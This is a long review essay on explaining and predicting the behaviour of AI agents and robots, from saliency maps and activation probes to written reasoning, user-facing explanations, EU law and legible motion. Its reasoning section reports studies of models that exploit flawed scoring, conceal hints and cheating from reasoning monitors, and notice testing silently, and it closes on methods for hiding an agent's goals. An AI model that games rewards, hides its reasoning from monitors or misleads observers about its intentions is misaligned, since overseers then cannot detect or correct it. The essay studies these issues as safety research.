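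Their other test hid every pixel, then uncovered 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the image, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The table compares the best of the methods with a map of random numbers, and higher scores are better.

| Game | How the test hid pixels | Best method | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
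| Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | Black | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | Random noise | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | Random noise | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The maps look good when the test covers pixels with black and worthless when it covers them with noise. Huber and colleagues could improve the noise results by changing how the methods that produce the maps cover the image, but the results for black then fell to about the level of a random map. The scores also varied widely between states. Each map seems to describe how the agent reacts to one kind of damage to the image, which is narrower than what people want to know.

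Researchers have since tried to build better maps and to use them more carefully. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network to draw maps specific to the chosen action, and reports that they are more faithful than those from earlier methods. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how the highlighting shifts during training, so it relies less on someone's interpretation of a single map. The problem with the tests remains. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, finds that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on how the test alters the image.

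Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the underlying problem is a lack of ground truth. Nobody knows independently how a deep network reaches its decisions, so nobody can judge whether an explanation is right. They consider decision trees too simple for testing explanation methods, which seems too strong for trees with thousands of nodes. They instead rebuilt the Atari console in differentiable form, and their versions match the standard emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now use an attribution method to identify which parts of the machine produced a pixel, then check the result against the known circuitry. A method that fails this test deserves little trust, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network, which is a very different kind of mechanism.

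### Plans inside a game-playing network

Other researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it runs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, and it might have learned either a large collection of habits or a way to plan.

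Bush and colleagues first guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They then trained linear probes, which predict one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never) from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Each layer has 32 activations per square, so a probe for five answers needs only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. These probes predicted the future pushes far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, which means the network had already computed much of the answer.

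When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths changed while the network was still computing. In one puzzle, the agent began with an obvious route and replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. The agent extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

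To test whether the arrows affected behaviour or were only a by-product, Bush and colleagues edited the activations, adding the pattern that the probe associated with a different direction. The agent formed the altered plan and carried it out. Because the plans passed this test, which the tunnel story failed, they are much better evidence about causes than a saliency map. In 2023, another group found 11 channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the position of a piece of cheese, and they could send the agent elsewhere in the maze by changing activations.

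These environments are small, and a probe can detect only what researchers chose to look for. A safety inspector could use the Sokoban probes to learn where the boxes are going, but could not rule out that something else also influences the agent's moves.

By December 2026, the largest interpretability teams had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team described its shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It was making more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic was already using monitors based on these tools, though the team did not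 consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm such findings by other methods, because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and a false detail can survive if it does not hurt the reconstruction.

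### Reasoning written before the action

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. As *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) explains, the model runs once, writes down some intermediate thoughts, and takes them as input for the next run, repeating this until it is ready to answer. The text is therefore part of the computation, unlike a saliency map, which a separate program produces afterwards. But each run also involves a great deal of arithmetic that never becomes words, so something the text leaves out may influence the model. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so it strengthens whatever text tends to come before a good result, whether or not that text is accurate.

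Developers now use this approach for machines that move among people. Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's 2025 driving model, writes a short account of what matters in the scene and then produces a path for the car. Reinforcement learning rewarded good driving, text that a larger model judged well reasoned, and agreement between the text and the path. NVIDIA reported that this training improved the quality of the reasoning by 45% and its agreement with the path by 37%. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. SocialNav, also from 2025, guides robots among pedestrians. One part of it can describe in words where it is acceptable to walk, and a separate part generates the route.

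A policy's explanation can match its action without being faithful, meaning that it states what caused the action. A car's policy might output text saying that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and the car might slow down, but because of the brake lights of the car ahead. With a pedestrian and no car ahead, it might not slow down. To test whether the text affects the car's speed, a tester could change it to "the road is clear" and leave the camera image alone. If the car slows as before, the text was not controlling its speed. The tester could also remove the pedestrian from the image and see whether the text and the speed both change.

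The DriveMind team, which built a driving dataset in 2025, ran a test of this kind. They trained driving models to reason and then plan, and removed some of the information the models normally had. Planning became much worse without data on the car's own motion and route, but hardly changed without the written reasoning, so the text in those models was mostly commentary and did little to produce the plan.

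For language models in general, the standard test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions, for example by adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They looked only at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer than its faithful ones, at about 2,000 word-pieces compared with 1,400, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more faithful one.

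The same researchers found that reinforcement learning on results alone made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

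These figures probably understate how much can be learned from the text in harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their reasoning when the task was too hard to do without it. OpenAI reported the same year that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of its systematic cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When OpenAI then penalised the agent for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding a driving model for text that reads well.

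Newer models also rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also identified an internal workspace in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

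### What a partner can do with incomplete text

A person who works beside an agent can use the text it produces without knowing whether that text is complete. Suppose a hospital robot stops and displays "Waiting for the child behind the bed to move." A nurse who sees no child there knows that the robot has misread the room, and can tell it so or walk around it. Checking a statement about the world in this way is much easier than checking a statement about the network.

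Text about the next action is also easy to check. If the robot writes "I will go to ward 3 next", anyone can see whether it does. A hospital could compare 500 such announcements with what the robot did and publish the result. If 490 were right, staff could plan around them, even if the reasons the robot gave were often wrong. The hospital would have to collect this record in its own corridors and with the current version of the model, since retraining could change how well the text predicts the action.

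The patient whose medicine came late is in a weaker position. If the robot writes that ward 3 had a more urgent request, the patient can ask whether that request existed. But if the robot also tends to avoid the patient's ward because the floor there is slow to cross, and never writes this down, the patient won't know to challenge it. To detect this, somebody would have to compare many deliveries, or change the floor in a simulator and see whether the robot's choice changes.

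## What do people need to know about an agent that acts among them?

Someone who shares a home or a corridor with a robot usually has a few seconds and one question, while an engineer can spend an afternoon on a decision tree and already knows what its inputs mean. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. In the work he surveyed, explanations are contrastive (they explain why one thing happened rather than another), select a few causes from many, and are part of a conversation.

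Suppose a home robot is clearing cups from Ana's living-room table. With three cups left, it stops and goes to the kitchen. Ana's father, Leo, is due to take his heart pills at six, the pills are in a kitchen cupboard, and the household has set the robot to put medicine before cleaning.

### Contrast, selection and conversation

If Ana asks the robot "Why did you go to the kitchen?", the right answer depends on what she expected instead. Miller calls the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If she expected the robot to finish the cups, the answer is that Leo's pills are due and the cups can wait. If she knew about the pills but thought they were in the bathroom, the answer is that they are in the kitchen. Both answers are true, but each is useless to someone with the other foil in mind. A Shapley value has a similar weakness, because it compares the agent's action with what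 the agent would do if it knew nothing, which is rarely the foil people have in mind.

A contrastive answer is shorter than a full one because it covers only what differs between the fact and the foil. But people seldom state the foil. Miller suggests using the normal course of events as the default foil, or inferring one from where the person is looking or pointing.

Many other things contributed to the robot's trip, including a charged battery and an open door. People usually pick one or two causes and prefer abnormal ones, so they would leave out the battery. Extra detail can do harm. In one experiment Miller describes, participants predicted a student's grades from his weekly study time, which was either 3 or 31 hours. When they were also given irrelevant facts about him, their predictions were less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when participants knew the facts were picked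 at random, which suggests people normally assume a speaker includes only what matters.

Selecting causes can make an explanation unfaithful, and not just incomplete, if a convincing false cause replaces the true ones. Miller writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust. This is poor advice for a robot in a home. If the robot had lost track of the cups but gave the pills as its reason, Ana would wait for it to come back and would never report the fault.

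A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. In another experiment, participants explained why a man named George had assaulted someone after a school fight. They gave the causes they thought their listener didn't know, so they described the circumstances of the fight to someone who knew George's character, and his character to someone who knew the circumstances. Ana knows about the pills but may not have noticed the time, whereas a visiting neighbour knows neither.

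Listeners also ask follow-up questions. In *REX* (2024), an online study of household robots, some explanations mentioned only a conflict with existing rules, and one participant responded, "but what rules?"

### When people want an explanation, and what it should contain

Most of Miller's evidence is about people explaining things to each other. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested some of these ideas on robots. A belief-desire-intention robot runs a program that keeps separate records of its assumptions about the world, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. Thirty-three people from academic institutions each read three to six short scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. In one, a user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first, without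 the cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Wang and colleagues describe this as three times as likely, but the probability rises by less than that. In their fitted model, it is about 42% at a surprise rating of 1, 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

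The table gives the average usefulness ratings, with an illustration of each type for the dishwasher scenario.

| Content | Illustration | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I am clearing away the cups." | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, so I have to open it first." | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | The same, plus "Then I will go to the table." | 4.06 |
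| Many current beliefs | A list of where everything is and what the robot can do | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | A list of all the planned steps | 3.34 |

Miller's account explains why the overall goal scored so badly. The robot would have had the same goal if it had gone to the table first, so the goal does not distinguish the fact from the foil, but the closed door does. The lower scores for the longer explanations also fit his point about irrelevant detail, although participants could read them at leisure and were not busy with another task.

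The study included only unexpected actions, so it cannot show how often people want explanations of routine ones. It also measured what people thought was useful, which may differ from what helps them work with a robot. Failures seem to create a strong demand for explanations. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) showed 372 people videos of a robot that failed to hand over a cup. The six versions differed in how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause, but viewers wanted an explanation in all of them. They asked why the robot had failed and, when it only shook its head, why it had disobeyed.

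Wang and colleagues turned their results into two algorithms. The first determines when the robot explains its actions. For each action *a*, the program keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that the user expects next. If the robot is about to follow *a* with an action outside this set, it gives an explanation, and the program adds the new action to the set. In Ana's living room, the set for "put a cup on the tray" might contain only "pick up the next cup". The trip to the kitchen would trigger an explanation the first time but not the next evening. The program can keep separate sets for different users, so a neighbour could still hear the explanation after Ana no longer needs it.

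If the sets start out empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions. Twenty actions give up to 400 ordered pairs, so designers would probably fill in the obvious ones beforehand. More seriously, the sets contain actions without their circumstances. If the robot leaves the cups next week because of smoke in the kitchen, the pair of actions may be the same as before, in which case the robot would say nothing.

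The second algorithm chooses the content. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and any larger plan containing it, then looks for the next action that will change one of those conditions. For the dishwasher, it finds the condition "door closed" and the action "open door". This explanation can be faithful because the robot used the same conditions to select the plan. A neural network trained on reward has no such list of conditions, so researchers would have to recover them from its activations, as some did with the box-pushing plans in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues have run both algorithms only in simulation.

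### Accurate answers in a few seconds

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built an explanation system for a physical home robot. The robot has five modules, including navigation and task planning, each with its own explainer. When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a module failed. If so, it uses the matching explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one.

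Love and colleagues staged 20 situations, including a blocked route and a robot still plugged into its charger. They varied the instructions and the questions to get 180 cases, and compared the system with two others. One gave all the robot's records to a single language model, and the other ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

| System | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Average time |
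|---|---|---|---|
| One selected explainer | 97% | 7% | 1.73 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 7.86 s |
| All explainers merged | 92% | 32% | 10.05 s |

Extra material can make an explanation false as well as long. When the robot was charging, the merged system correctly reported that charging had disabled navigation, but then added a planning mistake that had not happened. Speed also matters in a corridor, where a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2.4 metres while the fastest system prepares its answer, and 11 metres while the single language model does. However, three of the paper's authors judged the answers, without knowing which system had produced them, and no users took part. Most of the situations also had one known cause, which real incidents may not have.

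Language models can also shorten existing explanations. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 runs of a factory task in which a person and a robot inspected parts together. A logic-based program compared the runs in pairs, and a language model rewrote the program's reports. At the most detailed level, this cut the average length from 1,789 words to 132, and the reading time from about seven and a half minutes to half a minute. In a second test, a request for a shorter version cut the average from 121 words to 61.

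To check whether the meaning had survived, the researchers measured how many words the two versions shared, ignoring word order. By this measure, "plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" are identical. The test therefore can't rule out a reversed comparison, the kind of mistake that would matter most to a worker choosing between the plans.

### Norms and justification

When a robot behaves in a way people think it shouldn't, they want to know both what caused the action and whether it was acceptable. Miller distinguishes explaining how a decision was made from justifying it, which means showing why it is good. "It is six o'clock" gives a cause of the robot's trip to the kitchen, while "medicine comes before cleaning" justifies the trip.

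Norms also affect what people count as a cause. In a study that Miller describes, a professor and an administrative assistant each take one pen from a department's cupboard, and none are left. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the assistant's. If a robot and a visitor's bag together block a doorway where robots are not allowed to stop, people will probably ask about the robot.

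*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that uses ranked rules to answer users' questions about an agent's decisions. In one example, a robot shops for a user who wants glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. The robot has a rule to bring back everything the user wants and a stronger rule against leaving with unpaid goods. If the user asks why it did not bring both, the program constructs a course of action in which the robot does and compares the rules broken in each case. It replies that bringing both was possible but would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask which rules, and why breaking them would have been worse. If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, the program replies that buying the watch would have been just as good.

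People who judged these answers found them clearer than those from simpler versions, and trusted the robot more to follow norms. The justification is also faithful, because the ranked rules determined what the robot did. A language model could write an equally good justification for a network's action even if the rule it cited had played no part in that action.

### Private facts about other people

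*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a program that schedules nurses. The program receives penalty points for understaffing a shift or ignoring a nurse's preference, and it looks for the rota with the fewest points. A user can ask why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. To answer, the program forces Howard into that shift, builds a new rota and reports which policies it breaks. In this case, another nurse, Yanni, would lose her preferred day shift and have to work that night.

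Nine of 12 people surveyed said the explanation made sense on first reading, but five wanted more information. The explanation's claim that every possible rota with Howard on that shift would break a policy is also too strong, because the program stopped at a time limit before checking them all. According to a note, other rotas might break different policies, so the choice of Yanni was arbitrary.

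Merhout and Inclezan do not discuss the privacy problem in this example. If Howard asks, he learns which shift Yanni prefers and may blame her for his own schedule. Leaving out her name would help in a large hospital, but not on a ward where only one nurse always works days.

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, treat an explanation as a flow of information that designers must balance against privacy. In their example, a job applicant learns that the employer rejected them for asking for too much pay. If the applicant then sees a very similar person get the job, they can infer something about that person's salary.

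One paper defines explainability in terms of knowledge. A person knows the cause of an event if that cause is the same in every course of events that fits what they observed. The main example is an auction in which the price falls at each step and the first bidder wins. Suppose bidder 1 bids at step 3, but one of their two rivals has already won at step 2. If bidder 1 sees only their own bids, they cannot tell whether the winning bid came at step 1 or step 2, so they don't know how much earlier they needed to bid. Publishing all the bids would solve this but expose everyone's behaviour. In a third version, a public signal marks the first bid without identifying the bidder. Bidder 1 then learns what they could have done differently, but not which rival won.

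Finkbeiner and colleagues can check such requirements automatically in models with up to several thousand states. A home has many more, and people there know things that no model includes. For example, if the robot tells a guest that it is going to fetch "something for Leo" every evening at six, the guest may guess that it is medicine.

A robot can also change how it delivers a message. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), a robot taught 40 people some Japanese while a stranger sat nearby. It criticised everyone's pronunciation and handwriting in the same words, whatever their performance. It spoke the criticism aloud to half of them, and for the other half it looked for the stranger, turned its screen away from the stranger and displayed the criticism silently. The second group rated the robot as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, but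 the evidence on whether they felt less embarrassed was inconclusive. The messages were about the learner rather than the robot's own decisions, but a home robot could use the same method to tell Ana about the pills while a guest is in the room.

### Partner, bystander, affected person and operator

The four kinds of people around a robot would ask different questions about the trip to the kitchen.

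| Person | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the partner | Will it come back to the cups? | "Leo's pills are due. I will finish the table afterwards." |
| A guest, the bystander | Do I need to move? | "I am going to the kitchen. Please keep the doorway clear." |
| Leo, the affected person | Who decided when I take my pills, and can I change it? | "Ana set the time to six. You can ask her or your doctor to change it." |
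| A technician, the operator | Did the robot work as intended? | A log with the time, the rule, the sensor readings and the software version |

The answer meant for Ana would reveal Leo's medication to the guest. The answer meant for the guest would not tell Ana whether to clear the last three cups herself, and neither answer would help Leo change the time. The technician's log could contain everything the others need, but nobody could read it in a doorway, and it would expose the whole household's routine. The robot therefore needs to give different explanations based on the same record, so that they vary in detail without contradicting each other.

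Bystanders have the least background knowledge, and may have to guess what a robot's signals mean. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot on a university campus that needed help from passers-by. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at it and moved on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and two of those thought its waving flagpole was a greeting. Some people thought its beep was a warning not to bump into it. A plain request might have made the problem clear to these people, but another nine understood that the robot was in difficulty and still did nothing. One of them thought it would be rude to touch it.

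*Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, 2026) describes a method for making such requests specific. When something blocks a robot librarian's route, the program plans the route again as if each nearby object in turn had been opened or moved. It then ranks these changes by how much they would help, so the robot can ask someone, for example, to open the cabinet in front of it. In simulated libraries where an object in the direct corridor mattered, an average of 77.5% of the program's top two suggestions were relevant, compared with 60.6% for a method that considered only the objects' positions. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how often people would do what the robot asked.

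People also explain robots to each other. In a conversation transcribed in *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a man tells a robot to stop dancing, but it continues. One bystander says it has not finished its dance, and another tells the man he is disturbing it. The robot then says it cannot stop because it is not dancing. The bystanders had given reasons without knowing how the robot worked. An explanation meant for one person can reach others second-hand, with mistakes added. Observers may also guess a robot's goal from the direction it moves.

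### What EU law requires

European Union law treats disclosure and explanation as separate duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people who interact directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. A wheeled robot in a living room will rarely need a notice, but an artificial voice on the telephone may. The notice does not have to explain the system's actions.

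The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. The right covers most of the uses that the law lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. If an organisation bases a decision on an AI system for one of these uses and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether the right applies before then.

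An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. It lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested telling the person how different data about them would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation. By this standard, a decision tree with a thousand leaves would probably not be enough, even though the tree is the actual policy. If an explanation would reveal other people's data, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests.

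The hospital patient whose medicine came late may have no right to an explanation under either law. A robot's choice of which ward to visit first is probably not a high-risk use unless it amounts to emergency triage, and it may not count as a decision about that patient. The hospital would then have to decide whether to offer an explanation.

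## Should an agent's behaviour reveal what it intends?

When Ana's robot leaves the last three cups and turns toward the kitchen, she may watch where it goes and guess what it intends instead of asking. Most people who meet a robot will never see its policy or ask for an explanation, so what they learn about it depends largely on how it moves.

An agent with a transparent policy may still move in ways that don't reveal its goal. The rule "take the shortest route to the goal" is simple, but someone who doesn't know the goal may watch half the journey before they can guess it. An agent controlled by an opaque network can move in a way that makes its goal obvious almost at once.

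### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

When there is only one plausible goal, a predictable movement usually also reveals what the agent intends. But when a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, a straight reach is predictable yet fits either bottle for most of the way. If the arm first swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, although someone who already knew the goal would not have expected the swing.

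Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for the observer's guess. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let C be the cost of the path so far, from the start S to the current position Q, and let V(x, G) be the lowest possible cost of getting from x to the goal G. Then

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp( −[ C + V(Q, G) − V(S, G) ] )

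P(G) is the observer's belief before the robot moves. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of going to G by this path instead of by the best one. If the path would be a long detour on the way to G, G is probably not the goal.

Suppose the robot is about to clear either the left table or the right one. Ana thinks both are equally likely, and each costs 5 to reach. A first step straight ahead costs 1 and leaves a cost of 4 to either table. A step to the left also costs 1, but leaves 4.2 to the left table and 5.2 to the right one.

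| First step | Extra cost if the goal is left | Extra cost if the goal is right | Belief in the left table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 | 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 | 50% |
| To the left | 1 + 4.2 − 5 = 0.2 | 1 + 5.2 − 5 = 1.2 | 73% |

The last figure is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30) = 0.73, where exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(−1.2) = 0.30. The trip to the left table now totals 5.2 instead of 5, which is 4% more, and after a single step Ana has a fairly good reason to start on the right table herself.

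A path's legibility score is the average belief in the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early steps. If the belief after each of four steps is 50%, 50%, 80% and 95%, and the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 0.61. A path that produces 73%, 85%, 93% and 98% scores 0.83.

A weakness of the formula is that it considers only the difference between the extra costs. Extra costs of 10.2 and 11.2 also give 73%, but a robot that tripled the length of its trip would look broken. Dragan and Srinivasa found that a program maximising the score can exaggerate the path without limit, so they capped the path's cost.

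They tested the theory in online experiments. In the first, 432 people watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person, each heading for one of two goals. Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for being right early. They averaged 6.75 points for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, a small but statistically significant difference. Others rated how well the motion matched what they had imagined. The direct path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Five more people, asked what they expected HERB to do, gave five different answers. One thought its hand was big enough to knock over the other object. The formula needs a cost function that reflects what the observer expects, but people may have no shared expectations of an unfamiliar machine.

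A second experiment varied the cap on the path's cost. More exaggeration helped people name the goal sooner up to a point, then brought no further benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more likely to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

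### Legibility as part of the reward

An agent that learns from reward will normally take the straight path, because its return does not depend on what Ana understands. Researchers can change this by adding legibility to the reward. In a Policy Legible Markov decision process, which *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies to teams, the reward for an action is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing it:

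P(goal n | s, a) = exp(βQₙ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQₘ(s, a))

Here Qₙ is the value of the action if goal n is the true one, the sum is over all possible goals, and β sets how sharply the observer distinguishes between them. In Ana's living room, let Q be minus the total cost of the trip. A step to the left then has a value of −5.2 for the left table and −6.2 for the right one. With β = 1, the step earns 0.73, while a step straight ahead earns 0.5. The method needs all the Q-values, so someone must first solve the task for every possible goal.

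*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for each action that brings the observer's belief closer to the truth. If the distance from the truth is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true goal, the step to the left reduces it from 0.69 to 0.31 and earns a bonus of 0.38, multiplied by a chosen weight. (The paper's formula puts the belief and the truth in the opposite order, which makes the distance infinite whenever the observer has any doubt, so the software presumably does something slightly different.) A badly designed bonus could teach an agent to go round in circles collecting it, but without discounting, these bonuses add up to zero over any loop that returns the observer's belief to its starting point.

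Their opening example shows why a longer route can save a team time. A leader knows which exit of a maze is the right one, and a follower has to work it out by watching. If the leader takes the shortest route, two exits remain equally likely for five steps, so the follower has to trail behind and the pair needs 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer route that rules out one exit early, the follower can take a shortcut and the total falls to 16.

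Other methods include an explicit model of the observer. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) trains an agent to stay distinguishable from agents with other aims, and reports that this did not reduce the agent's performance when legibility was given moderate weight. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers observers who see only part of the scene. In all these methods the observer is a formula or another program, so rewarding the agent for informing it helps people only if they would draw the same conclusions from the agent's behaviour.

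### Recent experiments with people

Some robot arms for people with motor impairments share control with the user. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If the robot takes the shortest path, the user often can't tell whether it has guessed correctly, and keeps steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the arm's movements show its guess. At each moment, the program scores a movement by the logarithm of how many times more likely it would be under the guessed goal than under the most similar alternative. It multiplies this score by a weight λ and adds a term for progress. With the numbers from Ana's living room, a step to the left scores 1 and leaves 0.2 more to travel than a step straight ahead, so the robot would choose it whenever λ is above 0.2.

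Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two goals. Halfway through each trial, the researchers asked which goal the robot had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than guessing, and in 96% and 99% with the two legible versions. Some found the most legible version too assertive. Fifteen people then used a real arm. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the task 12% longer, about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion might help the user notice the mistake, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

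A robot can also announce what it is about to do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them what it would do next.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | about 88% |

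People who saw no signal did no better than chance at choosing among the six possible answers. Body movement tripled their accuracy but left them slightly less confident than no signal did. The comparison probably favours speech and text, because the videos had no street noise and displayed the text prominently. Cohen and colleagues also had not optimised the movements for legibility. Still, a robot that can display a few words should probably do so, and use legible movement for people who are too far away to read them or don't know the language.

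Legible motion may help less when people judge whether a robot will succeed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes and to push it back on course when necessary. Legibility had no significant effect on how well people judged when to step in, though with only ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed one. The robot's record mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of its mistakes when it was on course to succeed in only a quarter of trials, compared with 3% when it was on course in three quarters. They also interrupted the better robot more often when it was doing nothing wrong. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

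### Agents that hide their goals

Ana and the robot's work both benefit when she knows which table it will clear. But a competitor could use this knowledge at the agent's expense. The mathematics of legibility works equally well for misleading people, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends it to deception. If the robot is going to the table on the left but first steps to the right, then according to the formula Ana will be 73% sure it is going to the table on the right.

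Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to do either by changing the sign of one number. They maximise

E[reward] + β × I(A; G | S)

where the second term is the mutual information between action and goal in a given state, or how much an observer could learn about the goal from one action. To calculate it, the program compares the policy for the current goal with the agent's average policy over all goals. If the agent always goes left for one goal and right for another, and both are equally likely, each action reveals one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. If it goes up in either case, the action reveals nothing. A positive β rewards revealing the goal and a negative one rewards hiding it.

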